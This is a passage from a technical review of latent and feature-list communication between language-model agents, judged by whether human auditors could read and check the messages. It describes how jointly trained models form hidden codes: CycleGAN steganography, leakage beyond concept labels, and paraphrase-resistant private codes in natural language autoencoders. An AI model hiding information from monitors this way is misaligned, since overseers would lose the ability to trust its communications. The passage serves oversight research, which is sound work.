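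Nonlinear maps may still work better. In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) aligned Llama with Mistral using Procrustes, and the translated vector was closest to its correct counterpart 92% of the time. This is an easier test than reconstruction, because the right match only has to be closer than the other candidates. Wenzel attributed a performance loss of 3–10 percentage points to the linear alignment and found that nonlinear methods reduced it.

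### One dictionary for several models

Developers could avoid translation by training one dictionary for all the models from the start. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) did this for a vision model called DINO and for the image and text halves of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. Each of the three has its own encoder and decoder, but they share 8,192 feature numbers, so feature 279, which seems to mean "cat", should mean the same thing in all of them.

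Training encourages this by requiring each model's list to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own, and by making the models use the same features for each image. The system adds up the three encoders' scores for every feature and selects the 64 features with the highest totals, but each model keeps its own strengths for those features.

To measure whether a feature means the same thing in two models, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images on which the feature was strongest in each model and counted the labels people had given them. The overlap score is the sum of the smaller count for each label divided by the sum of the larger counts. If one model's images have 40 "cat" labels and 10 "dog" labels, and the other's have 30 and 20, the score is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20), or 0.67. The average score over all features and pairs of models was 0.80, but it fell to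 0.26 when the 64 features were selected separately for each model.

The higher score is hard to apply to messages, because features are selected by adding up every model's scores. Suppose the sender scores "hotel" at 5 and "Paris" at 3, while the receiver scores them at 1 and 6. If each list has room for one entry, "Paris" is selected with a total of 9 against 6 for "hotel", although the sender alone would have picked "hotel". A receiver that can contribute scores has already processed the same input, so it has little need for a message. Sharing the selection also produces some of the overlap directly, since a feature can only be active on the same images in every model. Shared selection gave a score of 0.73 even without training to reconstruct other models' activations.

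The reconstruction results have the same limitation. With shared selection, one model's list explained 41–56% of the variance in another model's activations. When each model chose its own features, the list explained 23–46% for messages into either half of CLIP. For messages from CLIP into DINO, the figure was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average. A system could train with shared selection and then let the sender choose alone, but neither set of figures measures that combination.

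The universal sparse autoencoder, an older method that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used for comparison, more closely resembles sending a message. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces the list and every model's decoder reads it. Its lists explained 39–47% of the variance when sent to CLIP and almost none when sent from CLIP to DINO. Its overlap score was 0.22.

A common vocabulary can also make a model's own activations harder to describe. Shared selection reduced the variance explained for CLIP's text encoder from 87% to 73%, though it raised DINO's from 7% to 69%. These models process images and captions, and agents built on language models may be easier or harder to match. For now, it is much easier to create a shared set of index numbers than a list of features that one model can produce alone and another can decode accurately.

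### Text, dense vectors and feature lists compared

Wenzel built three channels between language models, one for text, one for full activations and one for SAE features, and used probes to measure how well each preserved the differences between concepts. Probe accuracy was 99.4% for the feature lists, which were 28 times smaller than the full activations, and 80.4% for text. The lists therefore kept nearly all the information the probes used, which is encouraging for a format that discards the rest.

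Wenzel also checked which features survived when models wrote the message out as text and read it back in. About 88% of the original features disappeared, rather than just weakening, and different ones took their place.

On tasks involving concepts in several languages, the latent channel matched text but never beat it, despite the features lost in text, and adding latent features to a text message did not help. Wenzel had started from the hypothesis that models know things they cannot express in text, but concluded that the lost features mostly or completely encode surface form (the wording) rather than what the tasks required.

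The probe result is compatible with this, because a probe can use anything that varies with the concept, including incidental details of wording, while a receiver doing a task may need only the meaning, which the text had already conveyed. Wenzel says that finding any practical advantage of latent messages requires deeper tasks with more complex concepts.

If ordinary feature lists are similar, many entries in an audit log will describe wording, and the auditor will have to find the content among them. The round-trip result also means that an auditor can't reliably check a log by asking the sender to put its message into words, encoding those words with the same dictionary and comparing the two lists. With only about 12% of features surviving, the lists would mostly disagree even if the sender had been honest and the meaning was the same.

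### Compressing a working channel

Wu and Zhu went a step further than probes and fed the decoded features to a receiver doing real tasks. Their channel, called Vision Wormhole, connects Qwen3.5-9B with the much smaller LFM2.5-VL-1.6B. They report that feature lists make its messages 128 times smaller, but most of that reduction might be possible without a dictionary:

| What the system sends | Calculation | Bytes | Reduction |
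|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 1,026 × 512 × 4 | 2,101,248 | – |
| Four features at every position | 1,026 × 4 × 4 | 16,416 | 128-fold |
| Only the 18 content positions, at 16 bits per number | 18 × 512 × 2 | 18,432 | 114-fold |

Wu and Zhu make this comparison themselves, but they don't attribute the whole saving to sparse features. They did not test whether a receiver could rebuild the full message from the 18 positions. They also want comparisons with simpler compression methods at the same message size.

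With only one run per test, the accuracy results are difficult to interpret. The seven-task average barely changed with four features per position, but it fell with eight and then rose again with longer lists:

| Features per position | Seven-task average | HumanEval+ (coding) | MBPP+ (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 49.85% | 39.63% | 45.50% | 27.78% |
| 4 | 49.77% | 35.98% | 44.71% | 27.78% |
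| 8 | 48.27% | 35.37% | 46.03% | 20.71% |
| 16 | 48.99% | 37.80% | 43.12% | 21.72% |
| 32 | 50.40% | 37.80% | 43.92% | 28.79% |

The reconstruction with eight features was more accurate than with four, yet the GPQA score dropped by seven points. Chance seems the likeliest explanation.

The drop on HumanEval+ is a little more worrying because it appears at every list length. With four features, it amounts to six of the test's 164 problems. That could also be chance, but code was sensitive to distortion in Peng and colleagues' experiment too. One wrong name or symbol can make a program fail, so code plausibly depends on details that a short list leaves out.

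The 50 features that were ever active were nearly the same from task to task. On average, 91% of the features that appeared in either of two tasks appeared in both. If this reflects the channel rather than a failure in training the SAE, an auditor could learn little from which features occur. A medical question and a programming problem would produce much the same features, so the auditor would have to tell them apart by the features' strengths, positions or combinations. Wu and Zhu caution that each task's set combines features from many messages, so individual messages may differ more than the sets do.

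They also edited messages. When they replaced the features at the content positions with those from another message, the reconstruction followed the other message. But they did not check whether the receiver's answers changed. They also did not run the tasks without a message, so they cannot rule out that the receiver mostly ignored the channel. If it did, compressing the messages would not have hurt task performance, however much content was lost.

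### Recovering "thoughts" with a proof

In *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to give latent messages a firmer theoretical basis. Their system, ThoughtComm, searches for the hidden factors behind the agents' activations, and they prove that it finds the right ones under certain conditions.

They assume that

H = f(Z)

where H is the activations of all the agents joined end to end, Z is a set of numbers they call latent thoughts, and f is an unknown function that turns thoughts into activations. In their example, two agents consider how to get to the airport. The first chooses a car because of luggage and speed, and the second chooses a train because of speed and punctuality. Speed is a shared thought and the other two are private. A table can record which thoughts affect which agent:

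| | Luggage | Speed | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An entry is 1 if changing the thought can change at least one number in that agent's activation, meaning that some derivative of f is not zero. The system has access only to H. It trains an autoencoder to find thoughts and a function that reproduce H with as few links between thoughts and activations as possible.

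Zheng and colleagues prove three results for any pair of agents:

1. The thoughts the agents share do not get mixed with either agent's private thoughts.
2. One agent's private thoughts do not get mixed with the thoughts of the other agent.
3. The table of links is correct, except that its columns may be in a different order.

The proofs assume that the function f is smooth and invertible, so that no two sets of thoughts give the same activations, and that it varies enough across inputs for every link to show up. They also assume that the trained model matches the distribution of H exactly while using the sparsest possible set of links. Real training meets this last condition only roughly, because it uses limited data and an approximate penalty.

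Invertibility may be the hardest assumption to defend for language models. A smooth function from thoughts to activations cannot be invertible if there are more thoughts than activation dimensions. If models store extra concepts through superposition, and each counts as a thought, the theorems do not apply as stated. On artificial data that met the assumptions and had up to 1,024 hidden variables, the method recovered most of those variables.

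Even perfectly recovered thoughts would not be readable, because "identified up to relabelling" means that the mathematics determines the thoughts but not their order or names. In the airport example, the system might report that thought 2 is shared and that thoughts 1 and 3 are private. The same report would fit two agents who both cared about cost, or who both wanted to deceive the user. Someone would still have to label each thought by looking at when it is active, and these labels would have all the weaknesses of SAE labels.

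The recovered thoughts may also be mixtures. If both agents consider speed and cost, the results for a pair do not rule out the system returning "speed plus cost" and "speed minus cost" as the two shared thoughts. A third agent that considered speed but not cost could help separate speed from cost.

Sparsity in ThoughtComm also means something different from sparsity in an SAE, since it refers to having few links between thoughts and agents rather than few active features in each message. Every thought in ThoughtComm could be active at once, so an auditor may not have a short list to read.

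Three agents debated mathematics problems for two rounds, exchanging text as usual. ThoughtComm also turned the recovered thoughts into one or more vectors and placed them before each agent's next input. In nine of ten combinations of model and test, it beat a method that fine-tunes the agents. The largest gain was with Qwen3-1.7B on competition problems, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 93.0%. The exception was Llama-3-8B on school-level problems, where ThoughtComm scored 68.4% and the fine-tuning method scored 69.2%.

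These large gains may not come from communication. Zheng and colleagues trained the system on 500 questions from each benchmark, and a trained vector at the start of the input can improve a model's answers without containing anything from another agent. One vector worked about as well as sixteen, which fits either explanation, and comparisons with a single model and with fine-tuned agents cannot distinguish between them.

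### Swapping the messages

The audit by Zhang and Emu addresses this problem by changing only the message. The receiver gets the same question and prompt in each of four conditions:

- no message
- the sender's message about this question
- the sender's message about a different question from the same test, of similar length
- a message the receiver has produced for itself, using the same amount of computation

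The effect of communication then splits into two parts:

(right message − no message) = (wrong message − no message) + (right message − wrong message)

The first part is what any message of that kind does to the receiver, and the second is the value of the content. Zhang and Emu applied this to LatentMAS with two sizes of Qwen3 on school-level mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-C) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The results are in percentage points, with small differences due to rounding:

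| Test and model | Total effect | Any message | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-C, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-C, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

The total effect in the first row, −1.00, is misleadingly small because it combines two larger effects that nearly cancel. Receiving a latent message about the wrong question lowered the smaller model's score by 6.17 points, and switching to the right content raised it by 5.17. The receiver was using the content, but the benefit only made up for most of the disruption the message had caused.

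Each row is based on a small sample of 40 to 100 questions. Both parts of the first row are clearly different from zero, and so is the content effect for the smaller model on MATH-500, though its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 12.50. The reversal in the larger model on GSM8K could be chance.

A message can be useful even when a model writes it for itself. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored two points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though this difference may be due to chance. On MATH-500, however, the larger model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, with an interval from 2.5 to 20 points.

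Comparing messages with random noise can overstate how useful the messages are, because noise can itself lower accuracy. When Peng and colleagues replaced their translated messages with random noise, average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 48.8%, but some of that drop may have come from the noise. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested LatentMAS on the same model and reports 72.9% accuracy with real messages, about 43% with noise of the same magnitude, and 78.9% with vectors of zeros. The real messages did far better than noise but worse than zeros.

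Zhang and Emu also describe a finer version of their test that would suit feature lists well. It starts with the wrong message, restores one part of the right message, and measures how much of the difference this makes up:

share restored = (L_part − L_wrong) / (L_right − L_wrong)

Here L is the receiver's log-probability advantage for the correct answer. If L is −4 with the wrong message, −1 with the right one and −2 after restoring one part, that part accounts for two-thirds of the difference. If the message is a feature list, each part could be a single entry. Suppose a receiver has to name the country in which the user wants a hotel. Restoring "Paris" should move its answer towards France. If restoring "urgent" did the same, the label "urgent" would be wrong for that receiver. Tests like this check a feature's effect on the receiver, which labels based on the sender's activations don't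 show.

### LatentMAS with and without its messages

LatentMAS has attracted most of the follow-up work, partly because it needs no training. Its agents are copies of one model with different prompts: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a final agent that writes the answer. Each of the first three runs a series of latent steps. In a latent step, the model multiplies its last-layer activation by a fixed matrix and uses the result as its next input in place of a token. After its last latent step, the agent passes its whole key-value cache to the next agent.

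Zou and colleagues prove that this transfer is lossless, meaning the receiver computes the same thing from the cache as it would from the sender's latent outputs directly. The proof does not establish that those outputs are useful.

Yang and colleagues tested that by keeping the four agents, their prompts and the cached context, and removing only the latent steps. Average accuracy over seven tests was:

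| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 77.06% | 79.14% |
| Four agents, no messages | 79.16% | 81.64% |
| Four agents, latent messages | 72.92% | 64.20% |
| Four agents, text messages | 80.56% | 82.99% |

Adding the extra prompts without any latent messages raised scores by at least two points over a single model. Someone who compares LatentMAS only with a single model can therefore mistake the effect of the prompts for an effect of the messages. On GSM8K, for example, the smaller model scored 87.8% on its own, 90.1% with LatentMAS, and 90.7% with the prompts but no messages.

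Most of the larger model's loss in accuracy came from the matrix, which is meant to turn the model's outputs into suitable inputs. The smaller model uses the same table of vectors for inputs and outputs, so its outputs need almost no conversion. The larger one has two separate tables, and the matrix translates between them poorly. Coding suffered most, with the HumanEval+ score falling from 81.7% to 29.9%, and many of the programs were not valid code. When Yang and colleagues removed the matrix, average accuracy across the benchmarks recovered from 64.2% to 81.5%.

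The smaller model's accuracy instead declined gradually as the number of latent steps grew, from 79.5% with one step per agent to 64.3% with 80. To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues trained probes to identify the subject of science questions from the agents' activations. At the first step, the probes identified the subject from latent states almost as well as from the states of a model writing text. Over 20 steps, the latent states lost specific information. For the planner in the larger model, a score for identifying the subfield, such as a branch of physics, rose from 44 to 62 with text and fell from 47 to 23 with latent steps. A dictionary fitted to these messages might produce an accurate log from which an auditor could learn little beyond the general topic.

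Two other studies also found that the messages add little. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* found no significant loss on any of three tests after replacing the learned alignment matrix with one that leaves activations unchanged. Removing the transfer between agents gave similar or better results in mathematics and science. On code, latent messages did help compared with a single agent, but text helped substantially more. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found their largest losses on code. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports that the agents' activations are largely redundant. They contain a signal of whether the answer is correct, but a single agent's activations contain it equally.

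Zou and colleagues reported better results for the same system. With Qwen3-4B on easy science questions, they found 98.6% accuracy for latent messages and 96.4% for text, while Yang and colleagues found 95.4% and 97.6%. The newer study ran its main comparisons with one random seed, so neither pair of numbers is conclusive on its own. The comparison with the no-message control is still more informative, and latent messages did worse than that control on average in both models.

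### What is left of the case for replacing text

All these results come from tests in which the agents have little to tell each other. Every agent in LatentMAS sees the question, so the last one could answer it without any messages. Even text messages raised scores by only about 1.4 points on average over sending no messages, although the gain was 10 points for the smaller model on HumanEval+. If a channel has advantages over text, they are most likely to appear when the sender knows something the receiver does not.

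Ramesh and Li created that situation with their question about a person at a landmark, and activations did well. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) gives causal evidence that channels trained for a task can carry information between agents. But each channel had to be trained for its own task, and early attempts to reuse one on other tasks showed no detectable benefit. A matched comparison with text has not yet been done.

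Training also makes comparisons harder because it can improve a model's answers as well as its messages. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) gave a text-based system the same fine-tuning data as a latent one, and both scored 76.7% on a set of competition problems. The paper still concludes that learned communication has benefits beyond fine-tuning. Du and colleagues found that their trained messages beat fine-tuned models that reason in text, but they present the work as a feasibility study.

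Text can also do better than it does in many of these comparisons, depending on what the agents choose to send. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives agents different pieces of the evidence for a decision. In one task, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and the other knows which arrived. If each sends a short text message giving the probability of a match, both report 50% and the answer stays unknown. If each uses the message to name its connector instead, the answer is obvious.

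In another task, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual. When the second agent sent as much of the manual as would fit in 64 tokens, the team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the first agent sent the code first, the team answered all 100 correctly. Writing the manual in a more compact notation worked equally well, as long as the whole manual fitted. So an agent that loses information through text may need a better question or notation rather than a channel with more capacity.

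With more capacity, the difficulty can also shift from sending the information to using it. In Chu and Shen's test with a 1,024-entry manual in compact form, the receiver got the full text but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until they allowed it more reasoning. A receiver could have the same problem with a feature list that preserved 99% of the sender's information.

That leaves speed as the clearest advantage of latent messages. Even the study that found text superior for code reports that text is substantially slower, which will matter to developers who run thousands of agents. Feature lists would be attractive if they kept most of the speed advantage and people could read them.

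To test feature lists as messages, researchers would need to split the information between agents, give each channel the same computing budget, and compare text, full activations and feature lists on accuracy and time. They should include a blank message and a message about another question as controls, then swap single entries in the feature lists to see whether the receiver responds as the labels predict. Unless feature lists do well in this comparison, text is the better default wherever people need to read the messages and can wait for them.

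## Experiments: training a sender and a receiver through a readable bottleneck

Most of the models in these exchanges were frozen, and their latent messages rarely beat text. Developers who wanted more from a feature list would probably train both the sender and the receiver until the messages worked. This training would not in itself reward accurate feature labels.

The closest experiments involve pictures, image classifiers and tools for reading activations. In each, one network produces output that people should be able to read, and another network has to use it.

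### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, a system that converts pictures from one style to another, gave an early warning. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Two further networks checked that the results looked like genuine maps and photographs. Training also penalized anything lost in a round trip:

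‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y is a map. The map in the middle of the first round trip is a readable bottleneck. Ideally, it would carry the content of the photograph as roads, buildings and parks. But a map has no place for the color of a roof or the position of a tree, and G needed those details to rebuild the photograph.

F hid details of the photographs in the maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The same area of the map looked plain gray, yet G reproduced the dots almost perfectly. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the maps, they found faint, fine-grained patterns in areas that had looked empty.

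The hidden signal was fragile. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the signal. Smoother changes, on the scale of the visible map, had little effect, so G was relying mostly on the hidden pattern. This suggests that rounding feature strengths or adding noise to them could disrupt hidden signals, although networks trained with the noise might learn a code that withstands it.

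Both networks contributed to the code. Chu and colleagues could make G produce any photograph by adding a tiny pattern to almost any map. The pattern they needed became fainter as training went on, which means G became more sensitive to hidden signals. Nobody had rewarded the networks for secrecy, but the checks tested whether the output looked like a map, so a map with a hidden photograph passed.

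Chu and colleagues attributed the problem to the mismatch in content, since many different photographs correspond to the same map. They suggested storing the extra information separately, for example in a fourth image channel, so that F would not need to hide it.

### Leakage from named concepts

Concept bottleneck models are closer to feature lists, because their messages consist of named entries. One network scores concepts that people have chosen, such as the markings of a bird, and a second network predicts the answer, such as the species, from those scores. The scores can carry information that the names do not cover, which researchers call leakage.

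In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits to show that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They trained one network to score images on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", but used only images of other digits. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network that received only the two scores classified 69% of the digits correctly as odd or even, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores helped because they reflect how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5, and some digits resemble them more than others.

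In that experiment, the first network finished training before the second one started, so leakage does not require the two to adapt to each other. In another experiment, the two trained together to tell whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of the numbers. A network given the correct yes/no values of those two concepts reached an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because information about the third number had leaked into the scores for the other two.

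Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabeled score to hold the missing information, similar to the fourth channel Chu and colleagues had proposed. The new score did not reliably capture the third number, and the named scores still carried information beyond their labels. A feature message could have the same problem. If the dictionary has no entry for "urgent", joint training might encode urgency in the strengths of "hotel" and "Paris", even if the format includes a few unlabeled numbers.

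### Measuring the leak

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, I(a; b), which is the number of bits that one variable provides about another. Their main score for a concept is

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where c is the true yes/no value of the concept, ĉ is the model's score for it, y is the correct answer and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits.

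Suppose the only concept is "hotel", and the task is to tell whether a user wants to book anything, either a hotel or a flight. Half of all users want a hotel and, independently, half want a flight. The answer is then "yes" for three quarters of users, and H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether a user wants a hotel provides 0.31 of those bits. Now suppose the model gives these scores:

| What the user wants | Score for "hotel" |
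|---|---|
| A hotel, with or without a flight | 0.9 |
| Only a flight | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

If an auditor counts any score above 0.5 as "hotel", the concept is correct every time. But the second network can work out the exact answer from the score, so the leakage is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or 0.62. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information the scores add beyond the yes/no values, which is 0.5 bits here. In a feature message, the equivalent would be the information the strengths add beyond the list of indices.

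Accuracy does not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that looked equally good, then replaced the models' concept scores with the correct values. The last column gives how far each model then fell short of a network trained on the correct values from the start:

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with correct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
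| Table of numbers | Scores between 0 and 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Table of numbers | Unlimited scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Flat shapes | Stronger concept training | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Flat shapes | Weaker concept training | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Solid shapes | Stronger concept training | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Solid shapes | Weaker concept training | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

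The last model identified every concept and got every answer right, but its answers depended on something other than the concepts. Similarly, an audit log's labels could describe the sender correctly, and the receiver could perform its task correctly, without the log showing what information the receiver used.

Parisini and colleagues found four main causes of leakage. The training may put too little weight on the concepts, the scores may be able to carry more information than the concepts require, the set of concepts may lack something the task needs, or the second network may be too simple to combine the concepts properly. At least the first three seem likely in a jointly trained feature list, because the task loss doesn't depend on the labels, the feature strengths have more digits than they need, and every dictionary lacks some concepts.

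Leakage was close to zero only when models passed yes/no values and their two networks had been trained separately on the correct concepts. Coarse strengths alone may not prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured more information about the digits than expected, because the combination of values was informative.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage directly by retraining each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels are unrelated to the images or the answers. Accuracy should then drop to chance, and anything above chance is leakage. The paper's proposed method passed this test, but an existing method that transmits continuous scores leaked strongly.

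A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored almost zero because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the design cannot bypass its concepts.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

The closest experiment to a trained feature channel comes from Transluce, a research organization that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, wanted to answer questions about one language model by training a second to interpret its activations. The first model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stays frozen. An encoder turns its activations into lists of features, which the paper calls concepts. A decoder, which is another copy of Llama with a small trainable addition, receives the lists and answers questions. The encoder computes

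a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

where a is the activation at layer 15, W_enc has one row for each of 32,768 features, and b adds a learned offset to each score. Each list has 16 features per token position, and W_emb turns it into a vector, a′, which the system inserts at the start of the decoder. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so all the sizes match the running example.

The equation looks almost the same as an SAE's, but a′ does not have to resemble a, because training rewards only the decoder's success. W_emb starts with the same directions as W_enc but can then move away from them, so a feature's effect in the receiver could drift from the pattern its label describes.

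Huang and colleagues trained the system on ordinary web text. They cut each passage into three segments of 16 tokens. The frozen model read the first two, the encoder compressed its activations from the middle segment, and the decoder used the resulting lists to predict the third. The loss was

−Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, feature lists)

where sₜ is the token at position t of the third segment. The encoder and decoder learned together, without any human labels. Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the first model had assumed about its user. The encoder never has access to the question, so it cannot tailor the list to it and has to learn features that are useful for many questions.

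In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the features died, meaning they stopped appearing in any list. Huang and colleagues added a second loss that takes the features inactive for the last million tokens and nudges the 500 that best match the current activation towards it. This kept more than 90% of the features in use.

The interpretability score measured how well each feature's label predicted where the feature would be active. Coverage measured whether any feature tracked a given attribute of the user. Without the extra loss, the interpretability score stopped improving between 36 and 72 million tokens and coverage got worse, even though the decoder's predictions improved throughout. With the extra loss, both measures rose with more training but started to level off beyond about 100 million tokens.

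Readability therefore stopped rising with usefulness, but this is weak evidence that the two models developed a private code. Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve the first model's own predictions, without training a second model, and these leveled off too. Ordinary SAEs with 50 active features kept improving and overtook the trained encoder. The goal of predicting text therefore seems to be the cause. Huang and colleagues suspect this goal may be too easy to teach the encoder much.

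### What the trained encoder gained and lost

Joint training helped the receiver. Huang and colleagues tested the decoder on questions about the user's gender and age, which they had left out of its question training. From 36 million tokens onward, the decoder did about as well with 16 features per position as a similar decoder that received the full activations. With a frozen SAE in place of the trained encoder, the decoder performed poorly. This is awkward for an auditor, because a frozen dictionary is easier to label and check.

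One of the paper's examples shows how useful features can have unhelpful labels. A system message hinted that the user was male, and the user asked about warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The decoder had to work out whether the assistant was assuming a particular gender. Huang and colleagues give two relevant features from the list, one labeled as referring to "Jeff" in names or places and the other to the name "Luis" in various contexts. In a matching example with a female user, the labels referred to the word "gender" and tokens such as "her", "girl" and "she".

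An auditor could probably make sense of the second list, but might conclude from the first that the message was about two people called Jeff and Luis, neither of whom appears in the conversation. The features may respond to something like "male", with labels that are too narrow because the examples used to write them happened to contain those names. In that case, better labels would solve the problem. Or the features may mostly respond to the names, while the decoder has learned to treat faint activity in them as a sign of a male user. Then even a perfect description of when each feature is active would mislead the auditor. Adding the "Jeff" feature to an unrelated message and checking whether the decoder's answer changed to "male" would show how the decoder uses the feature, but not whether its label was too narrow.

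In a separate test comparing the two dictionaries, Huang and colleagues added the direction of a known concept, such as oceans or denim, to the first model's activations and looked up the labels of the 16 features that matched it best. Both dictionaries reliably contained something related, but the SAE had more labels that named the concept or something very close to it. The SAE was therefore somewhat better for a human reader, although the other dictionary worked better for the receiver. Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying a model's activations.

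The 16 features also left out information that the decoder could use. In one test, the decoder had to recognize that an elaborate prompt was tricking the first model into giving dangerous instructions. For the most complicated type of prompt, its success rate more than tripled when Huang and colleagues removed the bottleneck and gave it the original activations, even though it had never trained on them. Removing the bottleneck also made the decoder best at detecting when the first model had used a secret hint. More training narrowed such gaps in some tests, but developers of a working system would still have a clear incentive to widen the channel or bypass it.

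Huang and colleagues write that if the decoder were human, the concepts would be "human-legible by design". Their training only rewards features for being legible to another language model. They call that model a very rough proxy for a person, and the Jeff and Luis example shows how rough it can be.

### A bottleneck made of English

Natural language autoencoders need no separate labels because the message is written in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic and describe them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced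 the activation.

This would be an absurdly slow way for agents to communicate, since every activation becomes several paragraphs. It is a useful comparison because words, unlike index numbers, already have meanings when training starts. Each step of training works like this:

1. The system takes an activation h from the frozen model.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of it.
3. The reconstructor turns each description z into a vector R(z), and the system measures the squared error, ‖h − R(z)‖².
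4. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement to write more descriptions like the ones that led to small errors.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same method to Qwen3-8B, with eight descriptions per activation and 500 rounds of this joint training.

The squared error does not require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, and in some runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. They therefore added an initial stage of supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized what information a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this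 stage, the reconstructions explained about 30–40% of the variance. Joint training raised the figure to 60–80%, with a penalty on the verbalizer for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

With the supervised start, the descriptions stayed readable, although their writing quality declined steadily. They also contained many false statements about the text the model had read. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. The forum post *cycle consistent activation oracles* reports early results from a similar method, whose outputs were also often plausible but usually amounted to guesses about the surrounding text.

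To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. If the reconstructor had relied on particular phrases or on the order of the points, its reconstructions should have become much worse, but they became only slightly worse, and the difference did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions or removing contradictions harmed reconstruction more, but those edits also removed content. The researchers therefore found little evidence of hidden codes, though they still expect that enough optimization pressure would eventually produce them.

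### Codes that survive a paraphrase

These tests would catch a code in the wording but could miss one in the content. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Rome" whenever the activation represents Paris, and the reconstructor has learned to turn "Rome" back into Paris. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention Rome, so the reconstruction would still work even though the text would mislead every reader.

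*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports codes of this kind. The experiment used small models and artificial stories made by filling in blanks from fixed word lists, so Dingeto knew which statements about each story were true. To test whether the reconstructor depended on a statement, Dingeto changed that statement in the description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. In all five runs with the standard training method, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements.

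Dingeto then passed the same descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. Where codes had formed, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements still worked, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse. One code used a blank for a word the model had not yet reached when Dingeto recorded the activation. The activation could not contain that word, so the verbalizer was using the blank to signal something else.

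These are toy models with a tiny vocabulary, which may make codes easier to form. Evidence from larger models is mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studied published verbalizers and reconstructors for two models, Qwen and Gemma, with 7 and 12 billion parameters. For Qwen, a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbalizer worked as well on its descriptions as the one that was. For Gemma, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer did better in some tests, which suggests that the pair's convention was partly private.

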